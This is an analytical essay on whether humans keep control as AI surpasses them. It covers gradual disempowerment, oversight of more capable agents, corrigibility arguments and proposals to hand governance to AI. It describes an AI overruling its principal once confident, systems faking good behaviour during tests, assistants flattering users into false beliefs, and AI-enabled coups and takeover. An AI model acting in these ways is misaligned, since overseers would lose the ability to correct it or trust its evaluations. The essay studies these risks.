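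This result differs from the collapse that Korinek and Suh predict because the two models start from different economies. Restrepo's workers begin with only their skills, whereas Korinek and Suh's already rely on machinery, and AI gives the owners of that machinery a more profitable use for it. Under Korinek and Suh's parameter values, full automation cuts the wage to a little over a third of its starting level and roughly triples the return on a unit of machinery. Workers who set up a zone without AI would have to pay that higher price for their tools. Someone with a job and an average share of the machinery would be much better off, but few people own that much.

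### Who owns the machines

Thomas Piketty claimed that wealth tends to concentrate among ever fewer people. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, argues that he was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands gets little from a third hammer, so as the rich accumulated more tools, the return on each tool fell and wages rose. Trammell and Patel argue that robots able to use the hammers themselves would end this pattern, and nearly all income would go to whoever owned the robots.

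Ownership is already very unequal. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% held no shares in 2022. Among the poorer half, homes make up about half of all assets, and these homes contribute nothing to automated production. Trammell and Patel suggest that even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same returns after full automation, the Gini coefficient for income might settle around 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

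Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that their argument combines separate assumptions, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and whether the rich earn better returns. The most extreme forecasts need several of these to hold at once. The prediction that labour's share of income will fall is better supported. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* notes that this share falls towards zero in every standard model with sufficiently advanced automation, and compares the owners of machines to the world's non-Italians, who together earn more than Italians do. The comparison is partly reassuring, because Italians mostly live well on a small share of the world's income, but they also own most of Italy and so don't rely on wages alone.

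A government could use taxes to supply what people lacked. If output grew tenfold, a 10% tax on it would raise as much as the entire economy used to produce. Trammell and Patel think redistribution would become easier in one way, since governments would no longer need to leave people large rewards for hard work. But capital can move to countries with lower taxes. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one country raises its tax, and she puts all her new investment in the other. She would have twice as much in the low-tax country after around a decade at a 5% return, but within a year at a 100% return. Robot factories could also go almost anywhere, perhaps even into space, because they would not need a skilled local workforce. Trammell and Patel therefore want countries to enforce a progressive tax on capital together, though they admit that agreement would be hard to reach.

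They also think that democracy could survive after human labour becomes comparatively useless. People can have power because production needs them, but also because they could cause enough trouble that rulers have to listen. Just as people whose jobs no longer keep them fit go to the gym, a society could deliberately spread the power that work used to spread without anyone planning it. This hope is weak if it depends on people's ability to do damage. A population that could threaten its rulers would give them a reason to build stronger defences, and the machines that replaced its labour could also guard the rulers.

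### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case that people would lose their influence if they were no longer useful. The title refers to a slow loss of human influence as economies, cultures and states come to need people less, without any sudden takeover. People influence these institutions deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy, and also without trying, because the institutions can't function without their participation. Kulveit and colleagues think the second kind of influence matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

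In the economy, people have influence as consumers and as workers, and each role supports the other. American consumers account for about 70% of spending, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. A café sells coffee to people because they have money, and they have money mainly because someone needs their work. AI removes that need. A company that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to quicker rivals, and young people stop training for jobs they expect to disappear. People might still grow richer on dividends or state payments while the economy increasingly served machines. In a worse case, machines would outbid people for land and energy, raising prices beyond what people could afford.

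Culture has also depended on people, because stories, customs and beliefs survived only if someone remembered and repeated them. Beliefs that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear with those communities, which was a weak safeguard but limited the damage. If AI systems write, recommend and read most of what circulates, a harmful idea could keep spreading however much it hurt people.

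Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of Sydney, a moody and hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on in early 2023. Users posted their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney has done little harm and owes much of its fame to people who found it entertaining, but it spread partly because AI systems reproduce it so easily.

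People could also have a flourishing culture of their own but little influence on the wider one. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists use modern tools to produce remarkable work within states that others run. Carvalho (2025) makes a darker comparison to the cultural devastation that colonialism inflicted on such peoples, though he presents it as an unlikely extreme.

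States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that governments became more responsive partly because rulers who wanted money and armies had to bargain for them. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. Machines that patrol streets and process tax returns would free a government from both the need to bargain and the risk of refusal.

A state's dependence on its people has often protected them poorly. In Maoist China, the state relied on peasants for nearly all its food, and more than 30 million people starved after provincial officials exaggerated the harvests and the central government took the grain. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that states have done terrible things while they needed people, but they claim that such states eventually had to change course or collapse, and that an automated state would not have to.

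### A state that lives on AI profits

If a country gets most of its revenue by taxing a few AI companies and pays every citizen a generous monthly income, its government has more to lose if a company leaves than if citizens are unhappy. Ministers therefore listen when a company asks for weaker rules. Citizens who object can't strike, because nobody needs them to work, and they can't withhold taxes they don't pay. Closing a university no longer costs the treasury much in lost taxes. Citizens also depend on the state's payments for their rent, so a critic may worry about losing hers.

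A loss of economic influence thus becomes a loss of political influence, even though elections could continue, and it can also affect culture. The companies can spend their profits on persuading voters that the arrangement is good for them. If citizens ask the state to control the output of AI systems, they give it power over what they read. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, since each remedy relies on another institution under similar pressure.

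Political scientists have studied something similar in *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens. Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that such countries might have been undemocratic anyway. They followed individual countries over much longer periods and found no sign that growing oil wealth made them more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross then re-examined the same data and found that oil hindered democracy, but only from around the 1970s, when many governments took control of oil profits that had been going to foreign companies.

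Oil therefore seems to help existing autocrats stay in power more than it brings down established democracies. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and still is, which is encouraging for countries that have strong institutions before AI revenue arrives. Alaska's experience is less encouraging. The state has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor vetoed about half of it to save money. The state's supreme court upheld the veto in 2017, which showed that the dividend was less secure than a property right, although Alaskans could still vote the governor out.

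The Gulf monarchies are evidence against a simple link between usefulness and power. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreign workers do most of the work and have few rights, while citizens enjoy generous support. Citizenship has protected people there better than usefulness has. But even these governments need human soldiers and officials, whose loyalty they have to keep. A state that automated its army and ministries as well as its economy would depend on people far less than any oil state has.

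### Whether property and votes can outlast usefulness

Pensioners are the obvious counterexample to the comparison between displaced workers and horses. Tens of millions of people in rich countries have stopped working and live on pensions, savings and property, and politicians court them. They have kept their income and influence for decades without working. But the workers who pay for state pensions have a reason to support them, because they have ageing parents and expect to grow old themselves. The owner of an AI company may have no reason to expect that she will one day live on public payments. Pensioners also rely on nurses, judges and police officers whose work is still needed and who are mostly sympathetic to them. Pensioners show that a minority can live securely without working, but no society has yet tried this with nearly everyone.

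Others doubt that people would lose influence with so little resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the loss of influence but neglect feedback that would slow it, such as protest, political movements and open conflict. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If enough customers expect a bank to fail, their withdrawals can make even a sound bank fail. Similarly, workers who expected AI to make them powerless might strike or vote for restrictions while employers still needed them.

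This is a serious objection to any forecast of a smooth decline. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to weaken it. A general strike is a powerful threat when machines do a tenth of the work, but it loses its power as they take over the rest, so people would have to act before most of them had been harmed. Jedlička himself expects turmoil, with trends that may branch or reverse. This could leave people better or worse off.

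Aligned AI might also defend people who can no longer defend themselves. A woman with no job could have an AI agent that reads every bill before parliament, challenges the loss of her benefits and votes her shares. It would serve her because its makers designed it to, whether or not she was useful to anyone. Trammell and Patel add that AI might make agreements between countries easier to monitor and enforce. These possibilities weaken the argument from dependence, which assumes that whoever does the work will pursue somebody else's interests.

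Kulveit and colleagues answer that aligning each system with its user's intentions is not enough. A company's aligned AI would carry out the layoffs, and a minister's would help him avoid an election. The woman's agent would be up against these systems, which would probably have more computing power. It could win her case only if the courts still enforced her rights. Individual alignment therefore helps most where property and legal power are already widely spread. It also does not rule out people choosing to hand public decisions over to AI.

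In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi reject the idea of AI as a workforce that could simply take over from people. They compare large language models to markets and bureaucracies, which also summarise what huge numbers of people know and want, and rearrange relations among people in doing so. A bureaucracy has to settle conflicts between goals that have no common measure, such as whether to spend money on a faster road or a quieter village, and better calculation doesn't remove these conflicts. They conclude that adding AI to government offices would solve some problems, worsen others and create new ones, and that replacing bureaucracy altogether is plausible only to those who ignore what bureaucracies do.

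In their view, people still have a role because someone has to say what the village wants. But a ruler can settle a conflict by disregarding one side. In Programmable Mutter's *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, Farrell describes such an ambition behind DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the American federal bureaucracy. He argues that some of its supporters thought officials should answer mainly to the people at the top, and hoped AI would make them do so. Other reformers want officials to have more freedom to respond to the public, and the same software could serve that aim too.

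Farrell and Shalizi also retell a case from nineteenth-century Chicago, where grain merchants sorted wheat into a few grades so that buyers could trade it without inspecting every load. The owners of the grain elevators mixed poor wheat with just enough good wheat to qualify for a higher grade, and kept the difference in price. Farmers knew they were losing money but found it hard to explain how. Citizens may find it just as hard to explain what went wrong when an AI system decides their benefits, which would make a right to complain less useful to them.

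### Disempowerment in conversations with AI

Researchers have begun to look for a more personal kind of disempowerment in everyday use of AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two members of the team work at Anthropic, and two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team counts a conversation as disempowering if it leads the user to believe something false, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for such harm.

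Severe cases were rare. The most common was a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, for example when Claude agreed with a user that strangers were conspiring against her. This appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Signs that users had adopted false beliefs or acted on them appeared in 0.048%, and signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some had sent messages that the AI wrote for them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These last two figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may not tell the chatbot. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would still mean about 76,000 severe cases daily.

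The risk depended heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Claude models rated the conversations. On a test set, more than 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human's, a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

These rates are weak evidence of whether economies and states will stop needing people, because someone can use AI sensibly and still lose her job to it. Sharma and colleagues suggest a possible link: teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone even if the AI had shifted the teams' work away from what their human members valued. Researchers would need data on whole institutions to test the larger claim. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of national income and the fraction of major corporate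 decisions that AI makes.

In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average. They also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the mix of people sending ratings may have changed. Consumer choice is supposed to be one way people keep companies serving their interests. If users reward an assistant for flattering them or deciding for them, competition for customers will push companies to offer more of the same.

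## Whether the less capable can control the more capable

People who are no longer needed might still be safe if the machines obeyed them. Step 3 of the argument is that the machines would not, because whoever falls behind loses control as well as usefulness. Musk thinks this is close to obvious. He expects the human share of all intelligence to fall below 1%, and he told Patel that it was hard to imagine people being in charge with so small a share. He added that with a million times more silicon intelligence than biological, it would be "foolish to assume that there's any way to maintain control". In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), he said it was vanity to think that he himself would control an AI vastly smarter than he is, and that nobody would expect chimpanzees to be in charge of a far more intelligent species. When the interviewer reminded him that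 he had once feared people would become pet Labradors at best, he replied that "Labradors are pretty happy creatures".

The 1% figure doesn't show that people would lose control. The head of a company with 100,000 employees supplies about 0.001% of its brainpower, but she still runs it because the employees want their wages and expect one another to follow her instructions. People with a 1% share would have no hope if the other 99% acted together against them, but they could remain firmly in command of an enormous number of AI systems if those systems were obedient. The comparison with chimpanzees is harder to answer because it concerns how much more capable each machine would be than each person.

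Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, named this worry the *gorilla problem* in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* quotes his definition of it as the question of whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines. Campanella (2024) writes in *Which AI Risks Matter?* that the ancestors of gorillas gave rise by chance, about ten million years ago, to the lineage that led to humans. Humans and gorillas still share almost 98% of their genes, but gorillas now depend on people's goodwill, and most people who clear their forests bear them no malice.

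People, however, start with advantages over AI that gorillas never had over people, because they design AI systems, choose which ones to keep and give them their aims. Russell worries because these advantages must last. In *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022), he describes the task as retaining power, forever, over entities far more powerful than ourselves.

### What control consists of

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that writers often don't say what people would lose. They define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not certain to be met anyway, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it comes whatever anyone does, and a lottery winner doesn't control the draw, because they can't win reliably.

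Control, by this definition, has four requirements. People must be able to set goals and change them. They need a working loop of observing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. A heating system fails at this if its thermostat takes the temperature once a year. People also need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which engineers call *requisite variety*. A heating system that is too weak for a blizzard lacks it. Finally, anyone who does part of the work must have aims that fit well enough with the overall goal.

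Controlling outcomes does not always require controlling the AI. A delivery company can get its parcels delivered without deciding how each driver steers. Similarly, a village that grows its own food could keep control over what it eats without having any influence over the AI systems that run distant factories. If AI systems also ran the village's farms, the villagers would need control over those systems, meaning that they could set the systems' goals, check their conduct, and correct or stop them.

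People can have the power to set goals, check what is done or intervene without having all three. A saver can tell her pension fund to avoid arms makers but may have no way of checking what it buys. A bus passenger can see that the driver has missed the turning and be unable to reach the brake. Voters can dismiss a government without writing its successor's programme.

Chin and colleagues describe a case in which human review failed even though people kept all their formal powers. In May 2026, Starbucks Korea promoted a tumbler it called a "tank" on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that many Koreans read as mockery of the democracy movement. An AI tool had allegedly written the slogan. Seven people took part in a four-stage approval, some without opening the attachments. Someone reportedly added the offending words later without sending them for approval. The company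 still had the power to fire its chief executive, and it used that power.

The AI in that case was no cleverer than the staff. Sienicki and Sienicki also note that AI that does not surpass humans in every field can still be hard to control if people deploy it widely enough or connect it to important decisions. They add that people can keep control even as AI pulls further ahead of their means of governing it, because the safeguards may have had a margin to spare. Step 3 therefore needs a reason why a gap in ability would prevent people from setting an AI's goals, checking it or stopping it.

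### Weaker parties in charge

People already direct others who know far more than they do. Economists call what can go wrong the *principal-agent problem*. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes it as delegating a task to an agent whose motives differ from one's own.

A patient who wants to run again sets her surgeon's goal without knowing how to operate on a knee. She can refuse the operation, but once she is unconscious she can't check his work or stop it. She relies on his wish to heal people, on colleagues who would notice a series of botched operations, on the courts, and on her own ability to tell a few months later whether the knee works. If the surgeon were an AI far more capable than any human, she could still judge whether the knee works, but colleagues could review the surgery only if they were equally capable machines. She also wouldn't notice a fault that took fifteen years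 to appear until it was too late. And she might be too much in awe of the surgeon to ask questions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* notes that a large difference in authority can keep less experienced workers from voicing concerns.

Company directors usually know less about the business than the executives they appoint, but they set the executives' pay, hire auditors, and can dismiss the chief executive, after which the bank will no longer accept that person's signature. These controls sometimes fail even when the gap in knowledge is small. In 1999, Enron's directors waived the company's conflict-of-interest rules so that its finance chief could run partnerships that did business with it, and Enron went bankrupt two years later.

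Machine speed would make the directors' job harder. If a board met every three months and its AI executive worked 1,000 times faster than a person, each meeting would have to cover 250 years' worth of decisions at a human pace. To keep up as well as it does now, the board would have to meet about every two hours. The bank's refusal would still constrain an AI that needed the bank, but only if somebody noticed in time that a request should be refused.

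Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, describes three checks that let democracies hold central bankers to account even though few voters understand monetary policy. The banks publish minutes, their governors testify to legislators who employ their own economists, and politicians can appoint someone else. If the minutes are obscure, the hearings and appointments still work. Rost argues that a very large cognitive gap between the bank and its overseers would weaken all three checks at once, because each depends on the overseers' ability to judge the bank's performance for themselves.

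Whether the checks are independent could make a large difference. If three checks each miss a serious abuse one time in ten, and their misses are independent, all three miss the same abuse only one time in a thousand. If all three depend on a single judgment that fails one time in ten, they miss a hundred times as many abuses and are no better than one check.

Rost calls a gap "radical" once overseers can no longer judge the agent independently, so these checks fail beyond that point almost by definition. The argument does not show how much more capable a system must be to get there, and the answer probably differs from task to task. For example, anyone can tell whether an AI running the power grid keeps the lights on, however capable it is, but few people could tell whether its eighty-year climate plan was good.

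Stopping an agent also depends on the agent complying. In an emergency, the Roman Senate could appoint a dictator with sweeping powers for up to six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. According to Rost, the arrangement worked because Cincinnatus was not much more capable than other Romans, lived among people who expected him to step down, and would have suffered if he had refused. Modern emergency powers have tended to outlast their emergencies when such conditions weakened. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) observes that legal controls such as licences, liability and sanctions also presume that the state can compel obedience, which a superintelligence might be able to avoid.

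Infants and parents are the one pair in which the capability gap is already enormous. A baby usually gets what it wants by crying, although it can't check whether the milk is safe or replace its parents. The arrangement works because most parents love their children, and because relatives, doctors and courts, who are as capable as the parents, may step in when they don't. Greater intelligence doesn't make parents love their children less, and parents slow down for their children, so a difference in speed isn't a problem either. This is the most encouraging of the four cases for people who expect superintelligence. But parental love has a long evolutionary history, in which the children of indifferent parents were less likely to survive, and AI systems have only their training. Children also catch up with their parents in about twenty years, while people would fall further behind the machines.

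Musk's own safety proposal relies on rival experts. He told The Economist that a government official would struggle to know whether a new model was dangerous, but that competing companies could find out given a week or two to test it, and would gladly report a rival's faults. By his account, Amazon alerted the White House to the cybersecurity risks of Anthropic's model Mythos, and the government then intervened. So a government could act on a danger it had not found itself. AI systems might check one another in the same way, and Rost thinks that several systems with different aims could make up for some of the weaknesses of relying on one. People would still have to decide which system to believe when the systems disagreed, much as the doctor had to decide when to overrule a better diagnostician, and these checks would not protect them from a fault that every system shared.

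### Intelligence without access

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, doubts that intelligence brings power by itself. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) argues that an agent also needs knowledge and permission or access to act. A brilliant prisoner with no books, tools or visitors, for example, can change very little outside the cell. Luuk adds that gaining the knowledge often requires slow experiments.

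Luuk tested the idea with simulated agents that make discoveries by trying out hypotheses. An agent picks the best available hypothesis with probability *β*, which represents its intelligence, and otherwise picks at random. If a share *r* of the hypotheses would work, its chance of success on each try is

*β* + (1 − *β*)*r*.

If one hypothesis in ten would work, an agent with a *β* of 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time and an agent with a *β* of 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time, so the more intelligent one advances 4.8 times as fast. However rare good hypotheses become, its advantage can never exceed 0.9/0.1, or ninefold. Each test took 100 times as long in a physical setting as in a digital one, and even an agent that always chose well took about 95 times as long to finish there. In the digital setting, the more intelligent agent was 8.6 times as fast as the other, but only 2.8 times as fast when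 ten of the hundred possible discoveries required someone's approval, because a faster agent spends a larger share of its time waiting for permission.

These results give some support to keeping people in control of laboratories, bank accounts and power stations, instead of only limiting how intelligent AI becomes. They are weaker evidence about superintelligence. The ninefold ceiling comes from assuming that the less intelligent agent already finds the best hypothesis a tenth of the time. If it did so one time in a thousand, the ceiling would be 900-fold. The simulated agents also cannot influence whoever grants permission, whereas *From Slaves to Synths?* warns that a superintelligence might manipulate people into compliance. Luuk accepts that the protection is weakest where everything an agent needs is digital.

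People would not lose all control at once if machines surpassed them in intelligence. They could keep much of it for as long as the machines depended on physical things that people guarded. But people would have to keep refusing access while companies and governments had reasons to grant it, and some might choose to give up control.

### Machines that accept correction

Optimists can accept that people could not overpower a superintelligence but argue that they would not need to, because an aligned system may want people to correct it. Musk's plan to give AI the right values relies on a version of this hope. He told The Economist that, besides curiosity, the most important value for safety is a commitment to truth.

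Patel objected that Soviet and Nazi scientists had been truthful enough about physics to make discoveries. He also worried that an AI could design a rocket engine that people couldn't verify, and earn its reward by deceiving them. Musk replied that reality is the best verifier, since a badly designed rocket blows up. That is a good way to find out whether the engine works, but it doesn't show whether the designer is honest with its employers. Musk also wants tools that let engineers trace a mistake or deception inside the AI to its origin, which would help people check a system's conduct as well as its results.

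Russell offers a more exact reason why a machine might accept correction. He argues that engineers should not give machines fixed objectives, because a machine certain of its objective has reason to stop anyone from interfering. He proposes instead that machines pursue people's preferences while remaining unsure what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people say and do. Someone who reaches for the off switch then gives the machine evidence that it is about to do something she would dislike.

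Suppose that an AI managing a woman's affairs considers selling her house. It thinks the sale is equally likely to be worth +10 to her or −6, and she knows which. If it sells without asking, the average result is +2. If it does nothing, the result is 0. If it lets her decide, she approves only the good sale, and the average is +5. The machine therefore serves her best by leaving the decision with her. In general, where *U* is the value of an action to the person,

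E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

The left side is the average result when she decides correctly, and the right side is the best the machine can do alone. A machine that aims only to satisfy her preferences never loses by deferring to her if she makes no mistakes, but it gains nothing if it is already certain what she wants.

People do make mistakes, so the gap in ability matters again. If she decides wrongly in a share *e* of cases, deferring to her is worth 5 − 8*e*, which is less than the +2 from acting alone once *e* exceeds 37.5%. Now suppose the machine learns more about her and its estimate of the chance of a bad sale falls to 10%. Acting alone is then worth 8.4 and deferring is worth 9 − 9.6*e*, so the machine does better by ignoring her if she errs more than about 6% of the time. The more it learns, the fewer mistakes she can make before it has a reason to overrule her. Once it does,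 she is no longer in control, which leaves her better off if its estimates are right but unable to correct it if it is confidently wrong.

Russell acknowledges several open problems. People's actions do not always reveal their preferences; for example, someone who loses a chess game did not want to lose. Different people want different things. Preferences also change, so a machine might gradually shape them into ones that are easier to satisfy. An inventor bent on conquest could also leave out the machine's uncertainty about human preferences.

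Rost finds difficulties with each of the other ways a very capable system might accept correction. The system might value accepting correction, but giving it that value is part of the alignment problem. Its design might make resistance impossible, but nobody has demonstrated such a design for a superintelligence. It might be incapable of resisting, but then it is not the kind of system at issue. Rost leaves open the possibility that a capable agent would decide to accept correction through its own reasoning, because it needed people's trust. That reason would last only while their trust was useful to it.

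The philosopher Philip Pettit, whose theory Rost applies, holds that people are unfree if someone has unchecked power to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it. Even a perfectly benevolent superintelligence that nobody could overrule would keep people safe without giving them political relevance, while one that reliably obeyed their corrections would give them both safety and political relevance.

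### Getting it right before the gap opens

Pessimists reply that alignment has to work before machines become far more capable than people. While people can still check and stop a system, they can find and repair a fault in its aims. After that, they would need the system's cooperation to make the repair, which the fault itself may prevent.

The danger depends partly on how many times people have to succeed. If every new generation of AI carried an independent 1% chance of a fault that nobody could repair, people would have about a 61% chance of getting through fifty generations safely. But if the risk began at 1% and halved each time, because each aligned generation helped people build the next, the total risk would stay below 2% however many generations followed. Having to succeed indefinitely is therefore less frightening if alignment keeps improving, and optimists can add that people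 will have time to improve it if the gap in capability opens gradually.

By 2026, researchers had made only partial progress on alignment. Tools for looking inside AI models worked on systems in everyday use, but Rost notes that they identified individual features and did not explain decisions. Weaker supervisors could only partly oversee stronger models. A sufficiently capable system could exploit the difference between the measure it was trained on and what people wanted. Researchers still do not know whether a system able to resist correction can be built to accept it.

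Rost adds that this research moves fast, so some of these problems may prove easier than they look. But the optimist's reply about gradual progress works only if researchers solve them in time. Developers can test a system only while they are able to judge it. After that, they would have to trust its training to hold in situations where they could no longer judge it.

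## Handing decisions to AI by choice

Some people would trust AI enough to choose *handover*, a deliberate transfer of society's important decisions from humans to AI. By late 2026, people were arguing about handover more than about any other way of riding along. If it succeeded, people would live on as beneficiaries, perhaps very comfortably. They would give up political relevance by choice instead of losing it gradually as institutions came to need them less.

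Scott Alexander, co-author of *AI 2027*, defended handover in his October 2026 essay "Against Against Handover". According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Alexander distinguishes it from successionism, the view that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even at humanity's expense. Supporters of handover still put human interests first, but think that aligned AI in control might serve those interests best, which Alexander finds plausible. This view rests on the idea that government is a service that machines could automate like any other. Most people want clean water and don't mind that they play no part in treating it. They might come to feel the same about laws and budgets if a machine produced better ones.

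### From Kemalist AI to God

Alexander describes five versions of handover, which he calls Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. The first four are modeled on human institutions and would leave people with very different amounts of power.

Turkey's army long regarded itself as the guardian of the secular republic that Mustafa Kemal Atatürk founded. It overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980, and each time returned power to civilians within a few years. A similar AI guardian would leave taxes, schools and foreign policy to elected politicians. It would decide only whether the constitution was in danger and how to respond. People might still find it hard to remove, because a law to disarm it could look exactly like a threat to the constitution.

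An AI president would run the ministries and propose the budget. If people kept a legislature, courts and regular elections, they could vote it out. The arrangement would then be fairly easy to undo, provided the army obeyed the winner of the election and enough people still knew how to run a ministry.

A parliament of AI systems would write the laws. Each member might represent a group of citizens, who would keep the right to instruct or replace it. Members could also expose one another's mistakes. Citizens could undo the arrangement only if they had the power to dissolve the parliament and the parliament could not repeal that power.

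In political philosophy, a night-watchman state protects people from violence, theft and fraud and leaves everything else to them. An AI watchman would therefore decide very little, and people would go on running their own towns and schools, so it might be the gentlest of these rulers to live under. But it would need enough force to stop any government from starting a war or building a dangerous rival AI, so nobody could remove it against its will.

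In the God version, the AI has authority over everything. Once people were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned, Alexander would let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity. He suggests the prompt "please arrange the world as you see fit". In *Handing over humanity*, the scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) takes this to be the version he favours. People might still govern themselves, since a benevolent AI could conclude that they live better that way, but only for as long as the AI continued to think so.

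According to Teslo, the most concrete account of handover is *AI 2040*, a proposal by prominent members of the AI safety community. Any concrete plan must specify who declares an AI trustworthy and whether anyone can later take back the AI's powers.

### Lending power and giving it away

In 1997 the British government let the Bank of England set interest rates, expecting it to do this better than politicians facing an election. The government still sets the inflation target, and Parliament can repeal the law that gave the Bank this power. This is *delegation*, because the politicians gave up many decisions but kept the authority to take them back. Someone who lets an AI drive her car also delegates, on a smaller scale. After a permanent *transfer of authority*, the people who handed over the power can no longer take it back.

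To take power back from AI, people need more than the legal right to do so. They also have to notice that something is wrong, the AI has to comply, and somebody has to be able to do the work instead. A city that lets AI run its traffic lights can go back to timers in an afternoon. But if it also lets AI replace its judges, and the law schools close for lack of students, the council could still vote thirty years later to dismiss the AI judges, but nobody in the city would know how to conduct a trial. The delegation would then be permanent, even though no one had decided to make it so.

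The hardest part of keeping control over AI may be noticing when to intervene. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within five to twenty years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore". He expects finance, politics and science to become too complicated for people to follow. People could then hold every formal power to intervene without knowing when to use it.

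Whether people can take power back affects how sure of the AI they need to be. Suppose they rate life under their present government at 50, under a good AI at 100, and under a bad AI that they cannot remove at −1,000. If *p* is the chance that the AI is good, a permanent handover beats the present government only when

100*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*) > 50,

which means that *p* must exceed about 95.5%. Now suppose that people can dismiss a bad AI after a trial period that leaves them at 40. The trial is worthwhile when

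100*p* + 40(1 − *p*) > 50,

so *p* only has to exceed one in six. The ratings are invented, but they show why someone might sensibly accept an AI government on trial and refuse the same government for good.

### The hope for a better ruler

Supporters of handover argue mainly from competence. Mills (2026) summarises their reasoning in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. They think that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing it control becomes irrational or even unethical. Their usual example is the self-driving car. If statistics show it is safer than a human driver, people should drive far less, if at all.

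The self-driving car example works because everyone agrees that fewer deaths per mile means a safer car, and the passenger still chooses where to go. Governments also have to choose goals, such as whether to spend a windfall on pensions or schools. There is no agreed measure for that choice, so greater skill gives an AI a weaker claim to make it than to drive a car. An AI might still choose well by working out what people would want if they had heard all the evidence, and it would not need campaign donations.

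Another argument is that AI could protect people from human tyrants. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and rosehadshar (2025) warn that a small group controlling superhuman AI could use it to seize a country, and perhaps then the world. They consider this danger about as important as a takeover by AI itself and much more neglected, and they think one person ruling the world might be even worse.

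In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Gunitsky (2026) explains that the need for police officers, censors and bureaucrats, any of whom may shirk or conspire, has held dictators back. The most capable are the most dangerous, so dictators have tended to prefer loyal mediocrities, and their states govern badly as a result. AI could let dictators watch their officials more closely or do without them, but the machines might not be loyal either. Gunitsky retells a fable by Stanisław Lem about a king who kills his ministers and family, then has himself extended mechanically through the whole capital so that nobody is left to betray him. When he falls asleep, his dreams conspire against him.

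An AI that answered to nobody could refuse a dictator's orders, and if every great power trusted the same AI, it could also keep the peace between them. But AI could refuse a dictator's orders without governing, since designers could train AI soldiers and police to disobey unlawful orders while people continued to make the laws. An AI government could also serve a tyrant from the start. If the company that trained it had secretly built in its founder's wishes, handing power to the AI would be a coup.

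Making a handover reversible also weakens its protection against tyrants. If parliament can dismiss the AI, so can a dictator who captures parliament, but if nobody can, people have no remedy should the AI turn out to be bad. Someone who fears human rulers enough may accept that risk. Suppose, in the earlier example, that human government has a 20% chance of ending in a permanent dictatorship, also rated at −1,000. Keeping human government is then worth 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 1,000, or −160, and a permanent handover is better once *p* exceeds about 76%. Two people who trust the AI equally can therefore disagree about handover because one expects more from human government.

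### Testing a future ruler

Alexander's God version requires people to determine that the AI is fully aligned, and Teslo doubts that they ever could. Suppose that 90% of the systems a careful developer might build are good. A test passes all the good ones and catches half of the bad ones. The chance that a system which passes is good is then

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05) = 94.7%,

just short of the 95.5% that a permanent handover needed in the first example. Three independent tests of this quality would raise it to 98.6%. But if bad systems can recognise a test and behave well until it is over, they all pass, and the figure stays at 90% however many tests people run.

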